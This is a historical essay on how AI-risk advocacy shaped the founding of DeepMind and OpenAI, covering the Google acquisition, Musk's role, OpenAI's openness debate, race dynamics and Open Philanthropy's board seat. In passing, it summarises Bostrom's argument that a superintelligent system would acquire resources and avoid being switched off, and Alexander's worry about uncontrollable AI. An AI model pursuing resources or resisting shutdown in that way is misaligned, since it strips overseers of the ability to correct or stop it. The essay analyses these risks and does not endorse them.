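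Publicizing backpropagation depended more on particular people than discovering it did. Werbos's thesis had little effect for a decade, while the *Nature* paper changed within a few years what researchers worked on. If three or four well-placed scientists had chosen differently, the revival of neural networks could plausibly have come some years later. Computers were getting faster, so a later revival would have started with better hardware and advanced more quickly. The delay would have helped only if people had used it to work on alignment, which almost nobody was doing in 1986.

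## 2000 to 2015: safety advocates and the rise of DeepMind

Between 2000 and 2015, people who worried about superintelligence acquired an institute, an annual conference, a bestselling book and several rich supporters. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay in Palladium Magazine, argues that they used these resources to start the race they feared. In his view, they told everyone that superintelligent AI was achievable and immensely powerful, and entrepreneurs who believed them built AI companies. If he is right, the people trying to reduce AI risk lost some of their influence because of their own advocacy.

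### An institute to build AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. TIME (2023) counts him among the founders of alignment as a field, but the institute's original purpose was to build AI. Like Good in 1965, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and he assumed that a mind much cleverer than a human's would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided that nothing guaranteed this. The institute turned to the theory of "friendly" AI, though it still hoped to build such an AI itself. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

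This put the institute in the awkward position of having to convince people that someone could build superintelligence before they would worry about it. Most computer scientists still didn't believe it was possible. From 2006 the institute made its case at an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which attracted people who wanted to prevent a disaster, people who wanted to build AGI, and some who wanted both.

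### DeepMind's first money

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI companies, reports that they wanted to build AGI and believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. All three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, traces the contact to Yudkowsky's conference, which Thiel funded. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to get his attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making him DeepMind's first major investor.

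So Landau-Taylor is right that DeepMind got its start through people who worried about AI, but he overstates Jaan Tallinn's role. He calls Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to work on AI risk, a critical early investor. Tallinn's fund invested in the second and third rounds but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

In 2010, DeepMind might not have found the money elsewhere. Few investors were interested in AI after half a century of disappointments. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, explains that Thiel invested partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had stopped investing, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, to the reviewer's surprise, too mainstream.

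Geoffrey Hinton's experience that autumn suggests that Thiel had a point. Hinton and two graduate students had built the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton turned this down and held an auction. DeepMind bid briefly, Microsoft dropped out twice, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. That was almost twenty times what Thiel's side had put into DeepMind, for three people with no product. The large bidders had seen the results, and as far as anyone knows, none of them had needed Yudkowsky to tell them that AI was important.

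Google had also started a neural network group, Google Brain, in 2011. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind might have started a year or two later, or its founders might have gone to work for somebody else, but large companies would still have hired the researchers and bought the computers. For a while, though, there would have been no well-funded laboratory that openly aimed at AGI. Having such a laboratory mattered less for the technology than for what other people did in response to it.

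Elon Musk was one of them. In 2012 he told Hassabis that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a catastrophe struck the earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of catastrophes. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it (Isaacson, 2023, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*). A few weeks later he described the company to Larry Page, who ran Google. The review of Mallaby's book suggests that Musk's boasting about the investment may have been important in prompting Google to buy DeepMind. Page had other reasons too, including a demonstration of a DeepMind system that had learned to play Atari games. Still, this is probably the period's clearest case in which someone's worry about AI sped up its development.

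### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The Hinton auction changed his mind, since a small company could not match such prices for researchers. He also disliked raising money. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby thinks Hassabis understood early how much the race would depend on who could afford to keep going.

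The founders had four options, none of them good:

| Option | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $650 million, plenty of computing power, and agreement to the founders' safety conditions | one company would own everything |
| Facebook | a larger payout for the founders | no agreement to the conditions |
| Musk and his friend Luke Nosek | a buyer who shared the founders' worry | doubtful financing |
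| Staying independent | control stayed with the founders | constant fundraising and much less computing power |

Any buyer had to agree that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook refused these conditions, and Hassabis also thought, after talking with him, that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk and Nosek tried to finance a rival bid, and talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour from a closet at a party in Los Angeles. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

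The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months later, at Musk's company SpaceX. Isaacson reports that it never met again. Page and Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, both attended, which makes it hard to call the board independent. Musk decided that the board was worthless. Within months he had helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, with backing from Reid Hoffman, who had also been at the meeting. Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans in order to compete with it. The meeting may therefore have helped a competitor get started, although the board was meant to make AI safer.

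DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the unit's research would be overseen by a new Scientific Board, an internal committee with members from across the merged organisation. The ban on military use lasted longer, but in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. The researcher Alex Turner, whose resignation is covered in the 2026 post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Google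 called this an expanded role, but three engineers interviewed for Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) saw it as another step in a gradual loss of independence.

### What a better deal would have been worth

The sale of DeepMind is easier to assess than anything Wiener did or failed to do, because three identifiable people made the decision and had alternatives. The wider group of people worried about AI had very little influence over it. Tallinn could not have blocked a sale with his 1% stake, and Musk's objections had no effect.

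The founders also knew most of what they needed to know. Their request for the conditions shows that they thought AGI could be dangerous, and Musk had told them what he thought of Page. They could easily have seen that a company that owns all of a subsidiary can ignore a committee it set up itself. They had much less reason to think they could stay independent. The *Infinity Machine* review points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, later raised enough money on their own, so it was possible but hard. But nobody had done it in 2013, and even Thiel had stopped funding them.

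Their best option was therefore probably to sell to Google on stricter terms. They could have asked for a board with a majority of named outsiders, a contractual right to inspect research and delay its use, and a penalty if Google ignored the board, such as returning the technology to the founders. They had to get all this before signing, because Google had competitors for DeepMind in 2013 but none afterwards, which largely explains why the later negotiations failed. Google might have refused, but the founders would have risked little by asking, since they could still have accepted the weaker terms.

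Stricter terms probably would not have reduced AI risk by much. The board would have covered DeepMind but not Google Brain, whose researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Even a board with real powers can be forced to back down. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but agreed to reinstate him within five days under pressure from investors and staff. The choice of Google over Facebook also looks less important now than it did in 2014, because Google later abandoned or outgrew the conditions that it had accepted and Facebook had refused.

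A sale to Musk might have changed more. He would have had less reason to found OpenAI if he already owned the leading laboratory, and Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, that could take its time. But Musk might have run out of money, or quarrelled with Hassabis as he later did with OpenAI's other founders, and Google or another company would have kept competing. DeepMind's founders did lose something by selling as they did, but it was mostly control over their own company.

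### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

In July 2014, six months after the sale, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky had been saying much the same for years, mostly online, but Bostrom's book came from a university press. It became a bestseller after Musk recommended it in August, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom also warned that developers who feared being overtaken would neglect safety, and recommended that they collaborate.

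In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation co-founded by Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico to bring the two sides together. The guests included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, DeepMind's founders and prominent academic researchers. They produced an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, which thousands of people eventually signed. Musk then gave $10 million for such research, and by the summer the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Hardly any university researchers had received grants for this kind of work before.

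Landau-Taylor concludes that the conference was the more immediate inspiration for OpenAI, with Yudkowsky's ideas in the background. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, both signed the letter and co-founded OpenAI months later. The timing fits, and the conference may have introduced people to one another, but Isaacson's account suggests a stronger cause, Musk's grievance about the sale. Musk was already trying to stop Page from controlling AI in 2013, before either the book or the conference, and he turned to founding a laboratory after the safety council disappointed him.

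### Did the warnings do more harm than good?

Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had made a version of this accusation seven months before Landau-Taylor did. But Landau-Taylor also says he raised the concern in 2013, when he asked "a couple of top Rationalist leaders", one of them the head of MIRI, why their campaign would not inspire people to speed up the research. (The rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.) He recalls that both already knew the argument and thought the outcome plausible, and that neither gave any reason to expect the campaign's benefits to outweigh the harm. This is one man's memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the advocates cannot claim that the outcome was unforeseeable. Landau-Taylor concedes that he had expected something like the Space Race rather than the competition for profit between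 American companies that followed.

He adds that the movement supplied people as well as ideas. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, invited AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences.

One reply is that the same activity created the field of AI safety and put people who cared about it inside the laboratories. DeepMind formed a safety team, and Legg and researchers at OpenAI co-authored the 2017 paper on training systems with human comparisons. The two competing companies probably wouldn't have published it together if AI safety had been discussed only on Yudkowsky's website. But the method later helped turn language models into products that people wanted to pay for, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

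A campaign can raise the baseline risk and increase its own influence at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI risk would have been 20% if nobody had raised the alarm, and that nobody would have known how to reduce it. Raising the alarm makes AI arrive sooner and adds competitors, which raises the baseline to 30%, but it also creates a research field that could at best lower the risk to 15%. The advocates now have 15 percentage points of influence instead of none, but they need to use ten of them, two thirds of the most the field could achieve, just to bring the risk back to 20%.

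Those numbers probably overstate the harm the advocates did before 2015, because the Hinton auction shows how much of the acceleration came from elsewhere. Similarly, one participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argued that as AI improves, more people notice what it implies, and they will react in different ways whatever any movement plans. Still, an increase in risk much smaller than ten points could have outweighed the benefit of a field that was only starting to exist.

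Landau-Taylor's case is also weaker as a claim about harm than about hypocrisy. He sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon. If AGI were coming in the near future, he would want it sooner, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and a delay of five or ten years could leave a less competent government in charge. On that view, the advocates failed by their own standards but did no damage by speeding AI up.

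A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with parts of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* but not with this point. The commenter argued that if AI is dangerous, it will probably cause a series of smaller disasters first, and slower progress would leave more time to learn from them. Governments would then have more evidence to act on, even if they became no wiser. But this depends on the warnings arriving before the catastrophe and on somebody acting on them.

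The advocates most clearly misjudged who would listen. They said that AI would be enormously powerful and that it might kill everyone, and a listener could easily accept the first claim and ignore the second. Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes recordings of a private lecture in September 2025 in which Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

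## 2015: the founding of OpenAI

Thiel also pledged money to OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk, Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman launched with a small group of researchers on 11 December 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. The founders presented OpenAI as a way to make AI safer, but people name its launch more often than any other event as the one that most damaged the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

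### A non-profit with a billion dollars

In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, because it did not need to earn a return. It thought AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that the possible benefits and harms were equally hard to imagine. It said the world would then need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and it hoped to become one. It would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

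On the day of the launch, Conn (2015) reproduced OpenAI's launch announcement for the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, OpenAI says it wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

OpenAI also announced that funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The figure was largely Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them that this would sound hopeless compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, roughly a seventh of the $1 billion.

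### What the founders told one another

The founders' private reasons are unusually well documented because Musk later sued his co-founders and both sides published old emails, which are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

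A month later, on 24 June, Altman proposed that the laboratory should create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to everything that night, seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's safety board. He was already planning a competitor when the board met, so his disappointment with it may have strengthened his resolve but cannot have given him the idea. The timing also gives some support to Hassabis's complaint about him.

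In the June email, Altman also advised holding back a letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way, and then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then. He may have been right, but the founders did postpone another way of reducing AI risk for the sake of the laboratory.

In November, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to emails that OpenAI published. Employment contracts would refer to this rule. The rule covered only release, so researchers could have built a dangerous system without asking the board.

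Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. OpenAI stopped being neutral the day it launched, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired and proposed raising their pay. The founding researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000, and the day after the launch they each got another $100,000. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people.

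These emails are a selection, since OpenAI published those that embarrassed Musk, while Musk's lawyers had an interest in those that embarrassed OpenAI. But both sets show that the founders feared Google's control of AI at least as much as AI itself. Musk would have considered a superintelligence that obeyed Google a disaster, even though people would still have been in control and it would therefore not have been an AI catastrophe.

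### The lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued the following year, claiming that Altman and Brockman had used his donations to start a charity and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that he wanted both men removed and more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor.

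On 18 May 2026, after a trial in Oakland that began in April, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors took less than two hours, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Because they found the claims late, they did not have to decide whether the founders had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk announced an appeal.

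The trial still produced some evidence about motives. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that OpenAI's lawyers showed Musk had accepted in 2018 that the laboratory would probably need a for-profit arm to attract large investors. He had already suggested an ordinary company alongside a non-profit three weeks before the launch. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* discusses an earlier ruling in which the same judge wrote that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, though she thought it a toss-up whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

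None of this settles whether OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely. The founders' motives matter to that question mainly because they affect what might have stopped them. A better argument could have changed the minds of people who sincerely wanted AI to be safe, but people who wanted money or victory would have needed a different incentive. The founders seem to have wanted all of these things, and a lawsuit is unlikely to establish how much each one mattered.

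### Yudkowsky's charge

In a 2021 Twitter thread about Musk, Yudkowsky wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said that there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" until Musk wrecked it by making everything about who would own the technology. He also objected to the founders' idea that everybody should have their own AI, arguing that giving people something nobody can control does not protect them. He added that the net impact of the lives of the people involved in the launch was the harm it did "plus a rounding error".

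The remark about their lives is less exaggerated than it sounds if one accepts its premise. If the launch raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss is about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Very little that anyone does in business, including building reusable rockets, compares with that. So the dispute is about whether the launch changed the probability at all.

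Yudkowsky does not explain the mechanism in his thread, but it is a familiar one. A laboratory far ahead of everyone else can stop to test its systems and lose only time. Once a second laboratory is close behind, the first has to consider that it may lose the lead while it waits.

Take a laboratory that is about to finish a dangerous system. It thinks that releasing the system now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that six months of testing would cut this to 10%. It also thinks that its rival is careless, so that there is a 30% risk if the rival finishes first. These figures are invented, but they show how the decision changes as the rival gets closer:

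| Chance that the rival finishes first during the delay | Risk if the laboratory waits | Risk if it does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 24% | 20% |

If a laboratory has no rival, waiting halves the risk. If it has a close rival, it estimates that skipping the tests makes the world safer. Even a laboratory that is neither greedy nor reckless can reach this conclusion if it believes the rival is worse. If the rival is in fact just as careful and makes the same calculation about the first laboratory, both skip the tests, and the world runs a 20% risk although both would have preferred 10%.

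The emails contain both beliefs that this reasoning requires. Altman thought somebody would build AI regardless, and Musk thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won. DeepMind's founders had likewise believed they were the right people to build AI.

An agreement to slow down could solve the problem, but a second laboratory makes the agreement harder to reach. If each laboratory has an 80% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, a slowdown has an 80% chance with one laboratory, 64% with two and 33% with five. In practice their decisions are not independent, because most would agree only if the others did, so a single distrustful laboratory could keep all the others from agreeing. Each would also need a way to check that the others were complying, which is difficult when they hide their best results from each other.

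### Alexander's objection to openness

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, published a different objection six days after the launch. He worried less about the creation of another laboratory than about its plan to give away its findings. In an interview about the launch, the journalist Steven Levy had asked Altman and Musk whether their work would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs, controlled by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check.

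*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander 2015) argued that Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about, because he is assumed to have an AI that does what he wants, and nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that did what anyone wanted. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test her system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who ignores safety and wants to finish first. If they are otherwise evenly matched, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes her methods while she is still testing, Dr. Amoral, or anyone equally careless, can download them and switch the system on.

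He compared this to an imaginary group of people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise uranium. They invent a nuclear bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but that destroys a hemisphere if built slightly wrong, and they post the instructions to every household.

The argument depends on two assumptions that Alexander stated. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to react. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control. He agreed that if AI improves slowly and people can correct it as they go, there will be many similar systems, and OpenAI's concern about who controls them makes the most sense. AI has improved over years, with several companies close together, so the first assumption has not held so far. The second has held up better. The essay barely discusses openness when progress is gradual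 but control is unreliable, which is roughly the world's current situation.

The founders read the essay. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded an email that linked to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might be very dangerous. The sender's name is blacked out. Sutskever largely conceded the point within an hour. He wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits of AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. A few weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

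OpenAI followed Sutskever's plan fairly closely. It published its early research and much of its software, but warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, and it did not release the parameters of the larger models that followed. In 2023 Sutskever said publicly that the original policy of openness had been wrong.

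Competition also shaped these decisions. Willison (2026) quotes an email from the trial in which Altman told the board in October 2022 that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, before the company Stability or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding, whereas Alexander feared that publishing a model would help competitors. OpenAI did not release another language model with open weights (parameters that anyone can copy) until August 2025.

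Critics therefore blame OpenAI for publishing too much in its early years and too little later. Publishing methods early helps newcomers enter the field, and later secrecy makes it hard for the leading laboratories to trust one another. There is still a case for more openness, because a laboratory that knows its rivals are a few months behind can risk a pause, while one that has to guess may assume the worst. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia relied on inspections for this reason. Inspectors report to the other party and do not have to publish what they see, so laboratories could use inspections to reassure one another without giving their methods to everyone else.

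### How much cooperation was there to destroy?

Yudkowsky called the spirit of cooperation "nascent", and the evidence supports this description. The cooperation consisted of the Puerto Rico letter, Musk's research grants and DeepMind's safety board, none of which required a laboratory to slow down, share results or wait for others.

Competition was much further along, as the bidding for Hinton's group and for DeepMind had shown. Alexander, who had good reason to blame OpenAI, wrote that people in the field had told him competition was already heating up. He thought OpenAI looked like an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to make room for safety research. This makes him an awkward source to cite in support of Yudkowsky, because on his account OpenAI was a result of the race as much as a cause.

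Some cooperation also survived the launch. Eighteen months later, in 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on learning from human comparisons. OpenAI's charter promised that if another project valued safety and came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. DeepMind never had to decide whether it trusted this promise, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a project qualified.

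Still, DeepMind led the laboratories that openly aimed at AGI, and in 2015 only a few people would have had to agree on how to use that lead. Cooperation might have grown from there. The charge is stronger as a claim that OpenAI's founding lost the chance of such an agreement than as a claim that it destroyed an existing one.

### Would another laboratory have taken its place?

In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, describes a pattern of people who worry about AI founding new laboratories. The early talks between Musk and Altman were about being safer than DeepMind. A group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough later left to found Anthropic, and even xAI has a founder who had spent years saying he feared AI. If worry about existing laboratories regularly leads someone to found another, DeepMind would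 probably have gained a competitor founded over safety concerns whatever happened in 2015.

The examples are less independent than they look. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, where they learned to train large language models, and Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI. Without OpenAI, some of the later evidence for the pattern would not exist.

Musk is probably the best reason to expect a replacement. After his failed bid for DeepMind, he might well have started a lab himself even if Altman had never written to him, but he would have found it harder to recruit a team. On the morning of the launch he was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman assured him that Sutskever had. If Sutskever had declined, OpenAI would have lost its research director and probably some of the others who had agreed to join.

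The researchers would have had no trouble finding work. Brockman's list of competing offers included one of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory to the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. OpenAI initially moved scarce researchers between laboratories and added few new ones to the field. This is also true of the safety researchers it hired, whom its defenders often cite, since most could have worked at DeepMind.

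Somebody would therefore probably have challenged DeepMind within a few years, but that challenger is much less likely to have had the same people and the same willingness to bet on large language models. A challenger inside Facebook might have alarmed or excited the world less.

OpenAI initially had less money and fewer computers than Google, but it raised billions as soon as its results were promising. This undermines an otherwise good argument that OpenAI's founding gave people more time to prepare for dangerous systems. The argument is that if a richer laboratory had been the first to discover that making language models larger made them much more capable, it could have gone from that discovery to dangerous systems faster.

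### Critch's defence

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and at Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley, defended OpenAI most directly in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He judged that OpenAI had reduced the risk overall, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible. People who would never have read Bostrom could try a chatbot, see it make things up, and discuss something concrete. He thought OpenAI's testimony to Congress had also helped, and that its charter exposed it to pressure from staff and the public.

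Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%, and at less than 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest systems, and he wanted regulators to ban Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from training large models. This pessimism was why he approved of OpenAI. He reasoned that if only an informed public can bring about regulation, a company that informs the public does something valuable even while it builds the technology. He also warned that heavy criticism of the most forthcoming company would lead the others to say less.

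Critch's defence of OpenAI is about influence, which is the right basis for answering Yudkowsky. A world with ChatGPT may contain more danger and also many more people able to do something about it. But the benefit has to be judged by the same test as the harm, which is whether it would have happened without OpenAI. If another company would have built similar products soon afterwards, the public would have learned from those, and OpenAI deserves credit only for making that happen sooner.

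The benefit also depends on what people do with what they learn. In May 2023 it was reasonable to hope that public attention would lead to strong regulation. Meanwhile, the products have attracted a great deal of investment, and the investors have reason to oppose such regulation.

### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

Some people worried about AI responded to OpenAI by trying to gain influence over it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely linked to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it advise OpenAI on safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two of OpenAI's researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei.

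The money was about a fifth of everything the non-profit raised. In 2017 this was a sensible price for a vote on the board if OpenAI was going to exist anyway. The non-profit had no shareholders, so its directors had the final say, and a board vote was about as strong a position as an outsider could get.

The results of the board seat are harder to see. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director. Investors' returns were capped and the non-profit stayed in charge. Karnofsky may have helped to secure those terms, but no public evidence shows how much. By 2021 many of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had left. Karnofsky left the board that year, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. In 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. The seat was supposed to provide this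 kind of power, but Altman was reinstated five days later.

The grant also brought OpenAI money, staff and the approval of people who might otherwise have criticised it. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation, acknowledged in a 2021 interview that spreading concern about AI might have been harmful if it had helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI, and that effective altruists had not grappled much with this possibility. He did not claim that it had been harmful. The foundation probably bought some influence over OpenAI, but much less than the board's formal powers suggested, because the directors needed the consent of staff and investors who had never agreed to be governed by them.

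### What the founders could have done instead

Four or five of the founders decided whether OpenAI would exist, and hardly anyone else could have changed the outcome. The Future of Life Institute could not have stopped them, and no government was paying attention.

They also knew the main objections. Several had read Bostrom's warning about competition, and Alexander's essay reached them three weeks after the launch. But they did not know how AI would develop. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that the field lacked the key ideas and was doing badly with language. He also wrote that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people. Nobody could have expected him to foresee the later race to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such clusters.

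They had practical alternatives. Musk had seen what $10 million could do for safety research and could have given the rest of his donations to it. Altman could have published his letter on regulation at once. Before giving up on DeepMind's safety board, Musk and Hoffman could have pressed for it to have regular meetings and real powers. If the founders were determined to have a laboratory, they could have included the promise to stop competing from the start and asked DeepMind to make the same promise. This would have taken little effort and would have tested whether the spirit of cooperation was real.

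How much any of these would have changed the risk depends mostly on how likely it was that another lab would have taken OpenAI's place. Suppose that a serious rival to DeepMind adds ten percentage points to AI risk. If there was a 90% chance that some other rival would have appeared in time, founding OpenAI added one point. If the chance was 50%, it added five. People who agree about the dangers of a race can therefore differ by a factor of five on how much risk OpenAI added. The figure could also be higher or lower because the replacement might have been better or worse than OpenAI.

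### Faster, more dangerous or harder to prevent

People discussing OpenAI tend to conflate the claims that it sped up AI, that it raised the risk, and that it left people less able to reduce the risk.

The first is the easiest to support. OpenAI bid up researchers' salaries, made other laboratories hurry, and published methods that newcomers could use. Most of the acceleration came later, though, from its language models, which the founders had no plan to build in 2015.

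Faster progress raises the risk only if safety research fails to keep up, or if haste makes developers careless. Both seem likely, but neither follows from speed alone. The founders thought they were reducing a different risk, that Google would control the most powerful technology in the world. Alexander complained that they had accepted a greater risk of losing control of AI in exchange for a smaller risk of the wrong people having it, without ever explaining why the exchange was worth making, and they never gave him a good answer.

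Whether people lost influence depends on which people one means:

| Group | How the founding changed what it could do |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's leaders | They could no longer slow the leading work on AGI just by slowing down themselves. |
| OpenAI's founders | They gained a say that they would not otherwise have had. |
| Safety researchers | They gained another employer, but each employer had a reason to ignore them if a rival was close. |
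| Governments | They had one more company to regulate, and could still cover both with a single law. |

DeepMind's leaders clearly lost some influence, although Google owned their company and might not have let them use it. Governments lost almost none in 2015. The launch of OpenAI did serious damage if the best plan for reducing AI risk was voluntary restraint by a few friendly scientists. A law or treaty, which may always have been the better plan, remained about as feasible as before until the companies became rich enough to lobby against it.

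## 2017 to 2022: larger models, Anthropic and ChatGPT

In 2015 OpenAI's founders had no plan to build large language models, but by the end of 2022 the company had released ChatGPT. In between, AI developers published methods that anyone could copy, found a way to make language models do what users asked, and founded a third leading laboratory. Critics count these steps as losses of influence because they brought dangerous AI closer. The steps are recent enough that several people have tried to estimate how many months, weeks or days closer.

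### Three publications

Most language networks of the early 2010s processed text one word at a time and kept a running summary. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published a design called the transformer, which processes a whole passage at once. For each word, the network weights the other words by their relevance and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too big", a well-trained transformer might give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". Because the network doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next, developers can spread its training over thousands of chips.

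The older designs were an obstacle. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recalls that in mid-2017 he and a colleague at OpenAI tried to train an older kind of language model on people's ratings, but the result did not look promising enough to scale up. A team at OpenAI completed a successful version in 2019.

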